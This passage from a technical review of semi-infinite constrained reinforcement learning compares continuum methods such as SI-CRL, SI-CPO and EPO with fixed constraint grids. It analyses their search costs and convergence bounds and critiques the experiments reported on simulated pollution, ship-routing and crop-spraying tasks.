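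*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the goal in infeasible states. Its method estimates the probability that even the safest policy will break the constraint from a given state. The higher this probability, the more weight the agent gives to reducing harm and the less it gives to reward. From feasible states, the method still requires an expected cost of exactly zero.

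The remaining option is to use a constraint that can have slack. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an agent that is penalised only after something dangerous happens stops receiving penalties once it is safe, and so loses its knowledge of the danger. They replace the cost with a safety index $\phi$, which is higher when an obstacle is near or approaching fast, and require

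$$\phi(s')\le\max\big(\phi(s)-\eta_\phi,\ 0\big)$$

at each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\eta_\phi$ is a small required decrease. An action that moves the agent well away from danger satisfies this with room to spare, so the price can fall as well as rise. In four navigation tasks, the trained policies had no violations, while three standard methods with a zero cost limit continued to have some. In a simulated left turn through traffic, the cost rate was still about 0.5%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to other cars occasionally driving into the agent's car after it had stopped.

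## Checking every constraint and enforcing a few: where the cost goes

A sceptic can object that continuum methods are effectively grids, since they repeat a grid's work in every round and gain nothing from it. SI-CRL, SI-CPO and EPO all have to search $Y$ for violations, usually many times during training. A search can evaluate only finitely many indices, and if the designer knows only a Lipschitz constant for the violation, the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension of $Y$. A fixed grid needs about as many.

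Evaluating a constraint usually takes far less computation than training a policy to satisfy it. The objection's conclusion therefore doesn't follow, even though its claim about the worst-case computation needed for searching is largely right.

### The theory behind the objection

SI-CRL's number of rounds is bounded because each new index must lie some minimum distance from every earlier one, and only so many such indices fit in $Y$. With $L=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the violation changes at a rate of at most 11, so for $\eta=0.1$ that distance is $1/110$. If we cut an interval of length 1 into 110 equal cells, no cell can hold two such indices, so there are never more than 110 of them. On a unit square the limit is 12,100, and in six dimensions it is about 1.8 trillion.

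A fixed grid that keeps the worst violation to 0.1 needs 55, 3,025 and 28 billion points. In $m$ dimensions, then, the packing bound allows SI-CRL to list $2^m$ times as many constraints as the grid enforces. The published bound is looser still. Zhang and colleagues show that the number of rounds is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{diam}(Y)\,|S|^2|A|}{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}\right)^m,$$

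where $\mathrm{diam}(Y)$ is the greatest distance between two indices. For 20 states and 5 actions, $|S|^2|A|$ is 2,000. The smaller counts above don't need this factor, because the occupancy shares add up to 1.

SI-CPO's bound on iterations has no such exponent, but its random search does. Each iteration draws a fresh set of indices and keeps the one with the highest estimated violation, and the theorem requires the number of draws to grow as $(1/\epsilon)^m$. To come within 0.1 of the worst violation in the same example, at least one draw must land within $1/110$ of the worst index. For a 95% chance of this, the search needs 164 draws on the interval and about 9,100 on the square, three times the size of the grid. For a 95% chance that all 10,000 iterations succeed, it needs about 37,000 draws per iteration on the square.

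Random search has two advantages that this comparison leaves out. A set of 24 random draws misses a peak that covers 1% of $Y$ 79% of the time, but ten such searches all miss it only 9% of the time. A search grid that misses the peak once will miss it every time, unless the peak moves. In three dimensions, a grid of 1,000 points has only ten different values of each coordinate, while 1,000 random points have 1,000. The extra values help if the violation depends mainly on one coordinate.

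### Finding the worst index and proving that it is the worst

A cleverer search can do better than either, but how much better depends on the policy. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, determined how many evaluations it takes to find the maximum of a function to within $\epsilon$ and to certify the answer. For a violation $g$ with a known Lipschitz constant, the number is proportional to

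$$\int_Y\frac{dy}{\big(\max g-g(y)+\epsilon\big)^m},$$

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Indices far below the maximum add little to this integral, because a large empty region around them can't contain a higher peak.

Flat violations take the most evaluations to certify. If $g$ is constant, the first evaluation finds the maximum, but certifying it takes on the order of $(L_g/\epsilon)^m$ evaluations, where $L_g$ is a Lipschitz constant of $g$. Any gap between evaluated points could contain what Bachoc and colleagues call a hidden bump.

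A trained policy often has slack over most of $Y$. Suppose a policy exactly meets the limit on a 0.1 by 0.1 patch of the unit square, and the violation falls by 11 per unit of distance from the patch until it reaches $-1$, where it stays. If each search cell could be as large as the slack around it permits, about 70 cells would be enough to show that no violation exceeds 0.1, compared with 3,025 cells of equal size.

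Bachoc and colleagues achieve their bound with a practical algorithm. It divides $Y$ into cells, evaluates the centre of each, and adds the Lipschitz constant times the cell's size to get an upper bound for the whole cell. It then splits the cell with the highest upper bound and repeats. The worst violation never exceeds the highest bound among the remaining cells. The method needs exact evaluations and a Lipschitz constant that is not too low.

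### Rescoring a run and training on it

When the designer has a formula for $c_y(s,a)$, checking another index only requires rescoring the recorded runs with the cost at the new $y$. In two dimensions, EPO's four search grids have a total of 1,920 points. With a batch of 8,000 steps, a full search takes about 15 million evaluations of a short formula.

By a rough count, enforcing an index takes on the order of 100,000 times as much computation as checking it. Enforcement needs a Lagrange multiplier, a critic's prediction of future cost at every recorded state, and an estimate of every action's advantage, meaning how much more cost it leads to than the policy's average action. EPO also retrains the critic on every listed index. In each round, it makes ten passes over each of five batches, through a network with about 67,000 weights. This comes to roughly 10 million multiplications per step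 and index, compared with a few dozen operations for a check.

A method with a fixed list of constraints can narrow this gap by using a single critic with one output per constraint. Each extra output adds only about 257 weights, so the ratio falls to several hundred.

SI-CPO and its fixed-grid version, CRPO, train on one cost function at a time, so a grid of 10,000 constraints adds 10,000 checks per iteration but no extra training. The computation needed to enforce many constraints is therefore a reason to choose EPO over a grid method with multipliers, but not to choose SI-CPO over CRPO.

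The compute needed for checking also depends on what the index $y$ represents. Rescoring works for pollution because moving $y$ changes the cost of a voyage but not its route. If $y$ is the starting state, each index needs its own runs, or a critic whose errors are hard to know. If the cost comes from sensors at fixed places instead of a formula, a run can't be rescored for the places in between.

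The sceptic's comparison also omits the search needed to show that a grid-trained policy is safe between the grid points. Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, make this point about convex problems with uncertain parameters. Their method alternates between optimising and searching for the worst parameters, and typically needs about ten rounds. When each optimisation starts from the previous solution, the optimising takes only three or four times as much computation as it would if the uncertainty were ignored. They don't count the searches because certifying the final solution requires one anyway. But the exchange method searches in every round and the grid method only at the end, so the exchange method needs about ten times as much computation for searching, a factor that isn't exponential in the dimension.

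### How many constraints need enforcing

López and Still's survey reports that a convex problem with $n$ variables needs at most $n$ of its constraints to give the right optimal value. Shapiro (2008), in *Semi-infinite programming, duality, discretization and optimality conditions*, gives the conditions for this result. The index set must be compact, the constraint functions must be jointly continuous in the variables and the index, and some point must satisfy all the constraints. For any $n+1$ indices, there must also be a point that strictly satisfies the corresponding constraints.

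The number $n$ comes from Helly's theorem. If finitely many convex sets in $n$ dimensions have no point in common, then some $n+1$ of them have no point in common. If a finite list of constraints gives the right optimal value, then no point satisfies all of them and also beats the optimum. By Helly's theorem, some $n+1$ of these conditions cannot all hold. One of them must be the condition of beating the optimum, because the constraints alone are compatible. The other $n$ constraints are therefore enough to give the same optimal value.

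For the CMDP with 20 states and 5 actions, counting only the free variables lowers the limit on how many constraints can matter from 100 to 80. Usually fewer do. In a linear program without ties, each constraint that matters makes the best policy use one more action than it otherwise would. If the best policy takes a single action in each state, no constraint matters. One matters for the two-speed machine, which alternates at random between fast and slow. All 80 would matter only if the policy used every action in every state.

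No such limit holds for a neural-network policy. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) notes that a non-convex problem can have more essential constraints than variables, and *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives an example with three variables where every constraint is essential. The aim is to minimise $z$ subject to

$$z\ge-\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\quad\text{and}\quad z\ge x\cos\delta_i+y\sin\delta_i-1$$

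for $N$ angles $\delta_i$. With five equally spaced angles, the optimum is $-0.553$, and dropping any one of them lowers it to $-0.764$. With 100 angles all 100 matter, and with the full circle no finite set gives the exact optimum of $-0.5$.

The trained policies have been far from this extreme. EPO's working set rarely exceeded 10 indices in the ship task and stayed at about 5 in the crop-spraying task. Zhang and colleagues compared EPO with grids of up to 2,500 and 10,000 constraints.

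### When the search is easy

If the violation is concave in $y$, it has no separate peaks, and following the gradient uphill leads to the worst index. Under this assumption, Zhang and colleagues need a number of uphill steps proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{diam}(Y)^2}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

with no exponent $m$. SI-CPO then avoids exponential cost altogether. SI-CRL's search becomes cheap too, but its bound on rounds still grows exponentially, because the packing argument makes no use of concavity.

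Pollution, with its separate peaks, doesn't satisfy the assumption. Concavity is more plausible when $y$ is an uncertain parameter.

Mutapcic and Boyd list other structures that permit an exact search. If the underwater drone's energy use rises or falls steadily with each water condition, the worst case lies at a corner of the range, and the direction of each effect shows which corner. If the violation is convex in the conditions, the worst case is again at a corner, but the software may have to compare all the corners, of which there are 64 for six conditions. A fixed grid of those 64 corners would be exact, so this structure doesn't favour continuum methods. They do have an advantage when the violation is linear in $y$ and $Y$ is an ellipsoid, because the worst index can be anywhere on the surface, depending on the policy, and a formula gives it directly.

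### What EPO's search can miss

EPO assumes no such structure. It searches grids of 8, 16, 24 and 32 points per dimension, including both endpoints. On each grid, it finds the point with the highest estimated violation. If that violation exceeds $\eta$, EPO adds the point to the working set. If it lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, EPO starts a local search there. If the search finds nothing, or if the highest violation is below $-\eta$, EPO moves to the next grid. After the last grid, it stops and returns the policy as safe within the tolerance.

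On an interval of length 1, none of these grids has a point strictly between 0 and $1/31$. Suppose the violation is $-0.05$ everywhere except for a peak centred at $1/62$, with a half-width just below $1/62$. Every grid point then has a violation of $-0.05$, so with $\eta=0.01$ EPO never starts a local search and stops with a false certificate. If the violation can change at a rate of 11, the peak can reach about 0.13.

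The local search can miss a violated constraint. Towards the end of training, the constraints that limit the reward have violations near zero. The highest grid point usually lies near one of them, so the local search climbs a peak that the policy already keeps near zero. A second peak might reach 0.03 between grid points while its nearest grid point is at $-0.02$, and EPO would not start a local search there.

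Zhang and colleagues reply that costs and limits are typically smooth, so violations occur over neighbourhoods rather than at isolated points. This is a good answer for smooth problems. On an interval, an interior peak with a curvature of 11 is at most 0.0014 higher than the value at the nearest point of the finest grid.

Their ship task also seems safe, although all four grids miss the habitat. It is at the centre of the square, which falls midway between grid points because each grid has an even number of points per side. The nearest search point is 0.023 away, but pollution rises towards the ship's route. If a route well to one side deposits 0.03 at the habitat, 0.01 above the limit, then some search point on that side receives about 0.038 or more. The limit there is only 0.023, so the search would find the violation.

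A designer who wants more assurance can make the last search much finer than the others. With a rate of 11, limiting the error between points to 0.01 on a square takes 302,500 points, or 2.4 billion formula evaluations for a batch of 8,000 steps. That is a lot of computation to repeat every round, but it is reasonable to do once. In six dimensions, the same limit would take about $3\times10^{16}$ points, which is impractical even once. A policy trained on a fixed grid would need the same check for the same assurance.

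### What survives an approximate search

If the cost estimates are exact, an approximate search may miss violations, but any it finds are real. Every constraint it adds belongs to the original problem, so the working set remains a relaxation, and its optimal reward is still an upper bound on that of any safe policy. However, finding no violation no longer certifies that a policy is safe. Mutapcic and Boyd say that with an approximate search they cannot be sure whether a given solution is feasible.

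The convergence rates of Oustry and Cerulli hold for inexact searches, but they require more than EPO's search provides. The search must return an index and a guaranteed upper bound on the worst violation, and the gap between this bound and the violation at the returned index can be at most a fixed fraction of the worst violation. If the fraction is one half, a worst violation of 0.2 allows a gap of 0.1, while a worst violation of 0.01 allows only 0.005. The search therefore has to become more precise as the policy becomes safer. A fraction of 0.9 is allowed in theory, but it makes the convergence bounds 100 times as large as for an exact search.

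When the violation is quadratic in $y$ and quadratic inequalities define $Y$, Oustry and Cerulli compute an upper bound on the largest violation by solving a convex relaxation, without searching $Y$. The bound is exact if the violation is concave in $y$ and $Y$ is convex.

Before the final round, it may be more efficient to look for the index that tightens the bound on the optimum most than for the one with the worst violation. Turan and colleagues do this, and in the problem where the constraint at $y=2$ alone determines the optimum, they need just one index, while the usual method of adding the worst violation needs 27. They can use a local search because a poor choice of index slows the method down but doesn't invalidate the bound.

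### Noise in the estimated costs

So far the violations have been exact, but in training they are averages over a limited number of runs. If a run's cumulative cost lies between 0 and $C$, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives the number of runs that keeps the errors at $M$ indices all below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\beta$:

$$n\ge\frac{C^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\beta}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, costs of at most 1 per step give $C=10$. The table takes $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, and uses the earlier Lipschitz grids.

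| Dimension of $Y$ | Indices checked | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One index only | 1 | 18,400 |
| 1 | 55 | 38,500 |
| 2 | 3,025 | 58,500 |
| 6 | 28 billion | 139,000 |

Because the same runs are used for every index, the number of runs grows only linearly with dimension, even though the number of indices grows exponentially. SI-CPO's theorem likewise shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of runs SI-CPO needs per iteration grows as $1/\big(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\big)$, regardless of dimension.

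The upward bias in the highest estimate also depends little on the number of indices, because rescoring gives neighbouring indices nearly the same error. If a ship pollutes three separate patches, the errors behave roughly like three independent ones, however many points the search checks. The bias is then about 0.85 standard errors, compared with 2.5 for 100 independent errors. This bias wastes effort on constraints the policy already meets, but it doesn't make the policy less safe.

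The opposite error, accepting an unsafe policy, is more dangerous. EPO stops the first time a search finds no violation above the tolerance, so each round gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass. Suppose the worst violation is 0.02, the tolerance is 0.01 and the standard error is also 0.01. The policy passes a single check 16% of the time. If ten successive policies are equally unsafe, there is an 82% chance that at least one passes. A final check on a fresh batch with 16 times as many runs would almost never pass such a policy.

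Whether a continuum method is worth using depends partly on how this noise compares with the error between grid points. Suppose the cumulative cost has a standard deviation of 1 and the designer has 200 runs, so the standard error is 0.07. If the violation is smooth with a curvature of 11, a 13-point grid on an interval misses at most 0.01 of violation between points. Searching the whole continuum could then improve the policy by less than the noise, and the designer would do better to collect more runs. If the violation has sharp peaks and can change at a rate of 11, the same grid could miss a violation of 0.46, and collecting more runs would not reveal it.

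## What the experiments show and what they confound

Two teams have compared a continuum method with a fixed grid by training both on the same task. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University tested SI-CRL and SI-CPO on a sewage problem and the ship-routing task. A different group, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, tested EPO on a modified ship task and the crop-spraying task. The continuum method produced the better policy each time. But all the tasks are simulations whose constraints are indexed by location in a two-dimensional region, and some comparisons changed the training method as well as the treatment of the constraints.

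| Task | Continuum method | Grid points | Same training method for both? | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage | SI-CRL | 9 and other sizes | Nearly | 100 |
| Sewage | SI-CPO | 250, 500, 1,000 | Yes | 20 |
| Ship, 2023 | SI-CPPO (neural SI-CPO) | 250, 500, 1,000 | Yes | 20 |
| Ship, modified | EPO | up to 50 × 50 | No | 20 |
| Crop spraying | EPO | up to 100 × 100 | No | 20 |

### Nine well-chosen constraints

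In the sewage task, eight outfalls lie at random places in a unit square and only one discharges at a time. A controller chooses among four actions, and its choice influences which outfall discharges next. At distance $r$, the active outfall adds $1/(1+r^2)$ units of pollution per step. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at each place one millionth above the pollution that a controller acting at random would cause. They also drew the rewards and transition probabilities at random, and gave SI-CRL enough data that estimation error hardly mattered.

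When both methods used nine constraints, SI-CRL's policy had far smaller violations than the grid's. Over 100 seeds, SI-CRL also used fewer constraints and took less time to reach a given error, defined as the larger of the reward shortfall and the worst violation. The grid's linear program used nearly the same formulation, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the choice of indices.

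The small number of constraints makes sense for this problem. Pollution depends only on the share of time each outfall spends discharging. The eight shares add up to 1, so seven of them determine the eighth. By the Helly argument for convex problems, at most seven constraints are enough to give the right optimal reward. SI-CRL's list had room for all seven, but a nine-point grid would include them only by chance.

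SI-CRL enforced nine constraints, but in each round it checked for violations at 100,000 grid points and added the most violated constraint to the set it enforced. It could never have enforced a constraint off that grid, so in this experiment it was a fast way of solving a fixed-grid problem with 100,000 constraints. The experiment is good evidence for checking many constraints and enforcing few, but it doesn't test whether a continuum is better than a very fine grid.

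A very fine grid was practical here. Zhang and colleagues computed the true optimum, against which they measured errors, by solving a linear program with a grid of a million points. A standard solver can handle a program that large when there are only 32 state-action pairs.

SI-CRL's speed is more surprising, because it solves a linear program in every round and the grid method solves only one. Zhang and colleagues explain that adding a constraint changes little of the previous solution's structure, so the dual simplex method can repair that solution with much less work than starting again. In the experiments, they used the automatic method selection in the solver Gurobi and found that it made re-solving even faster. A designer with a fixed grid could get the same benefit by starting with a few grid constraints and adding others only when the solution violates them.

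### Fresh random points against a fixed grid

The second sewage experiment is the cleanest of the five in one respect, because SI-CPO and its baseline, CRPO on a fixed grid, differed only in where they checked for violations. Both used the same policy updates, settings and tolerance (0.013). At each of 10,000 iterations, SI-CPO checked 100 fresh random points, while the baseline checked the same 250, 500 or 1,000 points every time.

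SI-CPO converged in fewer iterations than all three grids, and each iteration was slightly faster:

| Search | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|
| 100 random points | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| 250 grid points | 0.23 ± 0.02 |
| 500 grid points | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| 1,000 grid points | 0.45 ± 0.04 |

The number of points explains the times. The three grid times lie almost on a straight line, at about 0.16 seconds plus 0.0003 seconds per point. The experiment did not include a fixed grid of 100 points, but the line predicts that one would take 0.19 seconds, the same as SI-CPO took. Random search was therefore no faster per point.

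The faster convergence is harder to explain, because searching 100 random points is less thorough than searching 1,000 grid points. There is a 45% chance that none of the random points lies within 0.05 of a given peak in the interior, whereas a grid of 25 by 40 points that includes the edges always has a point within 0.025 of the peak. The violation in this task is smooth, with a curvature of at most 25 when costs add up over a run with $\gamma=0.9$. By the curvature bound, such a grid can underestimate the worst violation by at most 0.0075, which is below the tolerance, so gaps between the grid points can't be the main reason the largest grid did worse.

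Zhang and colleagues suggest that fresh points reduce the bias of a fixed set, and that random search may exploit structure in the problem. Another possible explanation is that the weaker search missed more violations. When SI-CPO misses a violation above the tolerance, it takes a step to raise the reward instead of lowering a cost, so it may reach a high reward sooner. But missed violations alone should also lead to larger violations, and the SI-CPO policy that Zhang and colleagues plotted appeared to violate the constraints less than the one from the 500-point grid. Running both kinds of search at 100 and 1,000 points would separate the effect of randomness from the effect of the number of points.

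### Ship routing in 2023

In the original ship task, the ship sails from one corner of the unit square to the opposite corner, moving 0.1 per step, and the protected habitat is at the centre. At each step the ship loses $0.1\times(1+\text{distance to the goal})$, and it earns 5 on arrival. The straight route earns about 2.7 but goes through the habitat. Zhang and colleagues chose the limits so that a route along the curve $y=x^4$ is safe. That detour earns about 2.3, only about 0.4 less than the straight route.

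SI-CPPO, the version of SI-CPO that uses PPO and neural networks, found a safe and efficient route. The grid baselines converged slowly and oscillated, and the route from the 1,000-point grid was unsafe. SI-CPPO and the baselines used the same networks and settings. SI-CPPO searched for violations with a trust-region method, which climbs from a starting point to a nearby peak, and used 100 random points if that failed.

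SI-CPPO was not clearly faster here. An iteration took 11.39 ± 1.43 seconds, compared with 8.91 ± 1.50 for the 250-point grid, 10.05 ± 1.72 for 500 points and 11.78 ± 1.74 for 1,000. Its local search took about as long as checking 900 grid points.

Zhang and colleagues report that adding grid points didn't help. If the ship had been breaking limits between grid points, going from 250 points to 1,000 should have helped, because it roughly halves the distance to the nearest grid point. The lack of improvement suggests that the baseline wasn't meeting the constraints at the grid points either. That would be a training failure, and the experiment doesn't show why SI-CPPO avoided it.

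Unlike SI-CPO, SI-CPPO returns the last policy from training. That policy has no guarantee and may be on either side of the limit, which affects any comparison of final policies.

### EPO's two tasks

Zhang and colleagues kept the ship and the reserve but made the pollution decay more slowly with distance, as $e^{-15r}$ instead of $e^{-20r}$. They compared EPO with SI-CPPO and with CRPO on grids of up to 50 by 50 points.

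Their second task, crop spraying, takes place in a field 20 units long and 2 wide. The aircraft starts at the middle of the left edge, chooses a heading at each step, and earns 10 for reaching the right edge, plus a little for forward progress. At each step it delivers a dose of $1/(1+r^2)$ to a point at distance $r$. The required total dose is

$$2.8\sum_{i=1}^{3}e^{-\|y-P_i\|^2/0.5},$$

where $P_1=(5,1.5)$, $P_2=(10,0.5)$ and $P_3=(15,1.5)$ are the planting centres. A single step directly above a centre delivers only 1 of the 2.8 units it needs, so the aircraft has to spend several steps nearby. Rewards have a discount factor of 0.95, which encourages it to finish quickly, while doses have none. The grids in this task had up to 100 by 100 points.

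Zhang and colleagues describe EPO's policies as safe in both tasks, with competitive rewards. CRPO on a grid could not fully guarantee safety. SI-CPPO's policies were unsafe, and their worst violations fell more slowly and oscillated. Zhang and colleagues plot these results as curves averaged over 20 seeds. They argue that the small working sets, about 10 constraints for the ship and 5 for the aircraft, reduce computation, but they report no run times to show by how much.

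"Safe" here has to mean safe within the tolerance. The tolerance is 0.01 in the ship task, half the limit of 0.02 at the reserve, and 0.1 in the spraying task, about 3.6% of the dose required at a planting centre. A plot showing that the worst violation settles near zero is stronger evidence than meeting the stopping rule, provided that the search for violations behind the plot was finer than EPO's.

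### The solver changed along with the constraints

EPO trains with PPO-Lagrangian, which raises the reward and lowers the listed costs in the same update. CRPO does one or the other at each step. When EPO beats CRPO on a grid, the cause could be the working set, the multipliers or both.

SI-CPPO searches the continuum, as EPO does, but alternates between reward and cost, as CRPO does. If the grid were the main problem, SI-CPPO should have done well, but it was unsafe in both of EPO's tasks. Zhang and colleagues think its oscillations probably come from the alternation, and that explanation applies equally to CRPO. So these results give more reason to blame the alternating updates than the grid.

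The 2023 ship experiment suggests the opposite, because SI-CPPO and the grid baseline both used alternating updates and only SI-CPPO succeeded. The two experiments are compatible if alternating updates are so fragile that small differences in the search or the task determine whether they work. Neither experiment shows that a grid would fail with a more stable solver.

The methods may also differ in how much training they received. EPO's caps on the number of rounds allow up to 6 million steps for the ship and 16 million for the aircraft. An alternating method makes one update per iteration, so in a plot against iterations, EPO could have used more data by the same iteration. Plotting against environment steps would avoid this problem.

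CRPO is a practical choice because PPO-Lagrangian would need 10,000 multipliers for the largest spraying grid. But a designer could easily run PPO-Lagrangian on a 16 by 16 grid, with 256 multipliers and one critic output for each. If that policy were safe, most of EPO's advantage over the grids would be due to its solver.

### How much the grids could have missed

Both teams report the worst violation over the region without separating violations at grid points from those between them. The spraying task is simple enough to estimate the violations between grid points. The following calculation does not appear in the EPO paper.

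A 100 by 100 grid that includes the field's edges has a spacing of 0.202 along its length and 0.0202 across it. No place is more than about 0.10 from a grid point. The required dose has its sharpest peak at a planting centre, where its curvature is $2.8\times2/0.5=11.2$. By the curvature bound, the grid can miss at most

$$\tfrac12\times11.2\times0.1015^2\approx0.058$$

of the required dose. This worst case nearly occurs at the middle planting centre, which lies halfway between two columns of grid points. The requirement there exceeds the requirement at the nearest grid point by 0.057. At the other two centres the difference is only 0.014.

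A policy that met every constraint on this grid would therefore violate the constraints between grid points by at most about 0.06, which is below EPO's tolerance of 0.1. If training left violations of up to 0.1 on the grid, the total could reach about 0.16. Any larger violation would mean that CRPO had failed to meet the constraints it was already checking. The same argument would not hold for a coarser grid, because with 50 points per side the gap at the middle centre grows to 0.22.

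This estimate leaves out the variation in the dose. An aircraft flying straight past a centre delivers nearly the same total dose to neighbouring places along its path, so the dose varies little in the direction where the grid is coarse. Sharp turns could make it vary more. The estimate also leaves out sampling noise and how well CRPO met the constraints on the grid, which is the figure needed to settle the question.

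EPO's finest search grid has 32 points per side, which is coarser than the grid it outperformed. The middle planting centre again falls halfway between two columns, and the requirement at the nearest search point is 0.53 below the requirement at the centre. EPO therefore depends on its local search to detect a shortfall at the centre. If the aircraft just meets the requirement at the nearest search point, a local search from there would reach the centre and find the shortfall. But the violation at that point is close to zero, so EPO won't start a local search there if the highest violation on its grid is near another centre.

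Violations between grid points were probably small in the ship task as well. If the route passes well to one side of the reserve and the limits are the same as in 2023, the tightest constraint is roughly 0.1 from the reserve, on the ship's side, where the violation varies smoothly. Its curvature there implies a violation between grid points of about 0.001 or less for a 50 by 50 grid, a tenth of EPO's tolerance. This estimate wouldn't hold for a route so close to the reserve that the sharp peak of pollution beneath the ship mattered.

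### The same method, safe in 2023 and unsafe later

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that SI-CPPO found a safe route, but a later paper, also by Zhang and colleagues, found its route unsafe. The two findings are compatible because pollution decays more slowly in the later experiment, which makes the task considerably harder. For example, the 2023 team used the curve $y=x^4$ to set the limits. With the original decay, a ship following that curve in steps of 0.1 deposits about 0.008 at the habitat, below the limit of 0.02. With the slower decay, pollution spreads farther and the same route deposits about 0.045, more than twice the limit, so the ship has to take a wider detour.

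The later result shows that SI-CPPO's success in 2023 may not carry over to a harder version of the same task. It comes from a separate group, but that group was proposing a competing method, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own algorithm than the baselines. Because the task also changed, it is hard to tell whether the second group could have reproduced the original result. Running EPO on the 2023 task would help, since the first group reported a safe route and iteration times for that task.

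No independent replication of the original comparisons has turned up, and the EPO paper is the only later work found to run SI-CPPO. Neither team reports using these algorithms in a deployed system. The first team has released its code, so other researchers could check the 2023 results without rebuilding the experiments.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

A fairer experiment would use one solver, such as PPO-Lagrangian, with three ways of handling the constraints:

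1. Enforce every point of a fixed grid, with one multiplier for each.
2. Enforce a working set that changes during training, as EPO does.
3. Enforce only the worst violation, with a single multiplier.

All three would use the same networks, tolerance and number of environment steps. Each method's cost critic would take the index as an input, so that EPO wouldn't benefit from a better critic. The fixed grid should also run with a safety margin, because a designer who knows the grid leaves gaps would normally allow for them. The times should include a final check of the whole region, which a grid method would otherwise skip.

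After training, the researcher would measure two violations on fresh runs: $G$, the highest at any index that training enforced, and $W$, the highest that a much finer search finds at any index. Suppose a grid policy has $W=0.12$. If $G$ is 0.11, the solver failed to satisfy the constraints it was given, and a finer grid would make little difference. If $G$ is zero, the whole violation lies between the grid points. For EPO's working set, $W-G$ would measure the extra violation at indices that EPO had missed or dropped.

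The index set also needs more than two dimensions. With two, a grid of 10,000 points is practical and, in the spraying task, already fine enough to keep the gaps below the tolerance. The ship task could naturally be extended by adding wind speed and wind direction to the index, alongside place, and requiring the limits to hold for every wind in a given range. If wind affects the spread of pollution but not the ship's movement, the costs for every wind can be calculated from the same recorded voyages, so the extra dimensions need no extra simulation.

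With 50 points per dimension, the fixed grid would grow from 2,500 constraints to 6.25 million. PPO-Lagrangian would need a much coarser grid, perhaps four points per dimension, or 256 in total. EPO would also be hard to run, because its four search grids would have about 1.4 million points in total, and scoring a batch of 8,000 steps at every point would take nearly 12 billion cost evaluations per search. Training on a working set of five or ten constraints would still take little compute, but EPO would probably need a better search.
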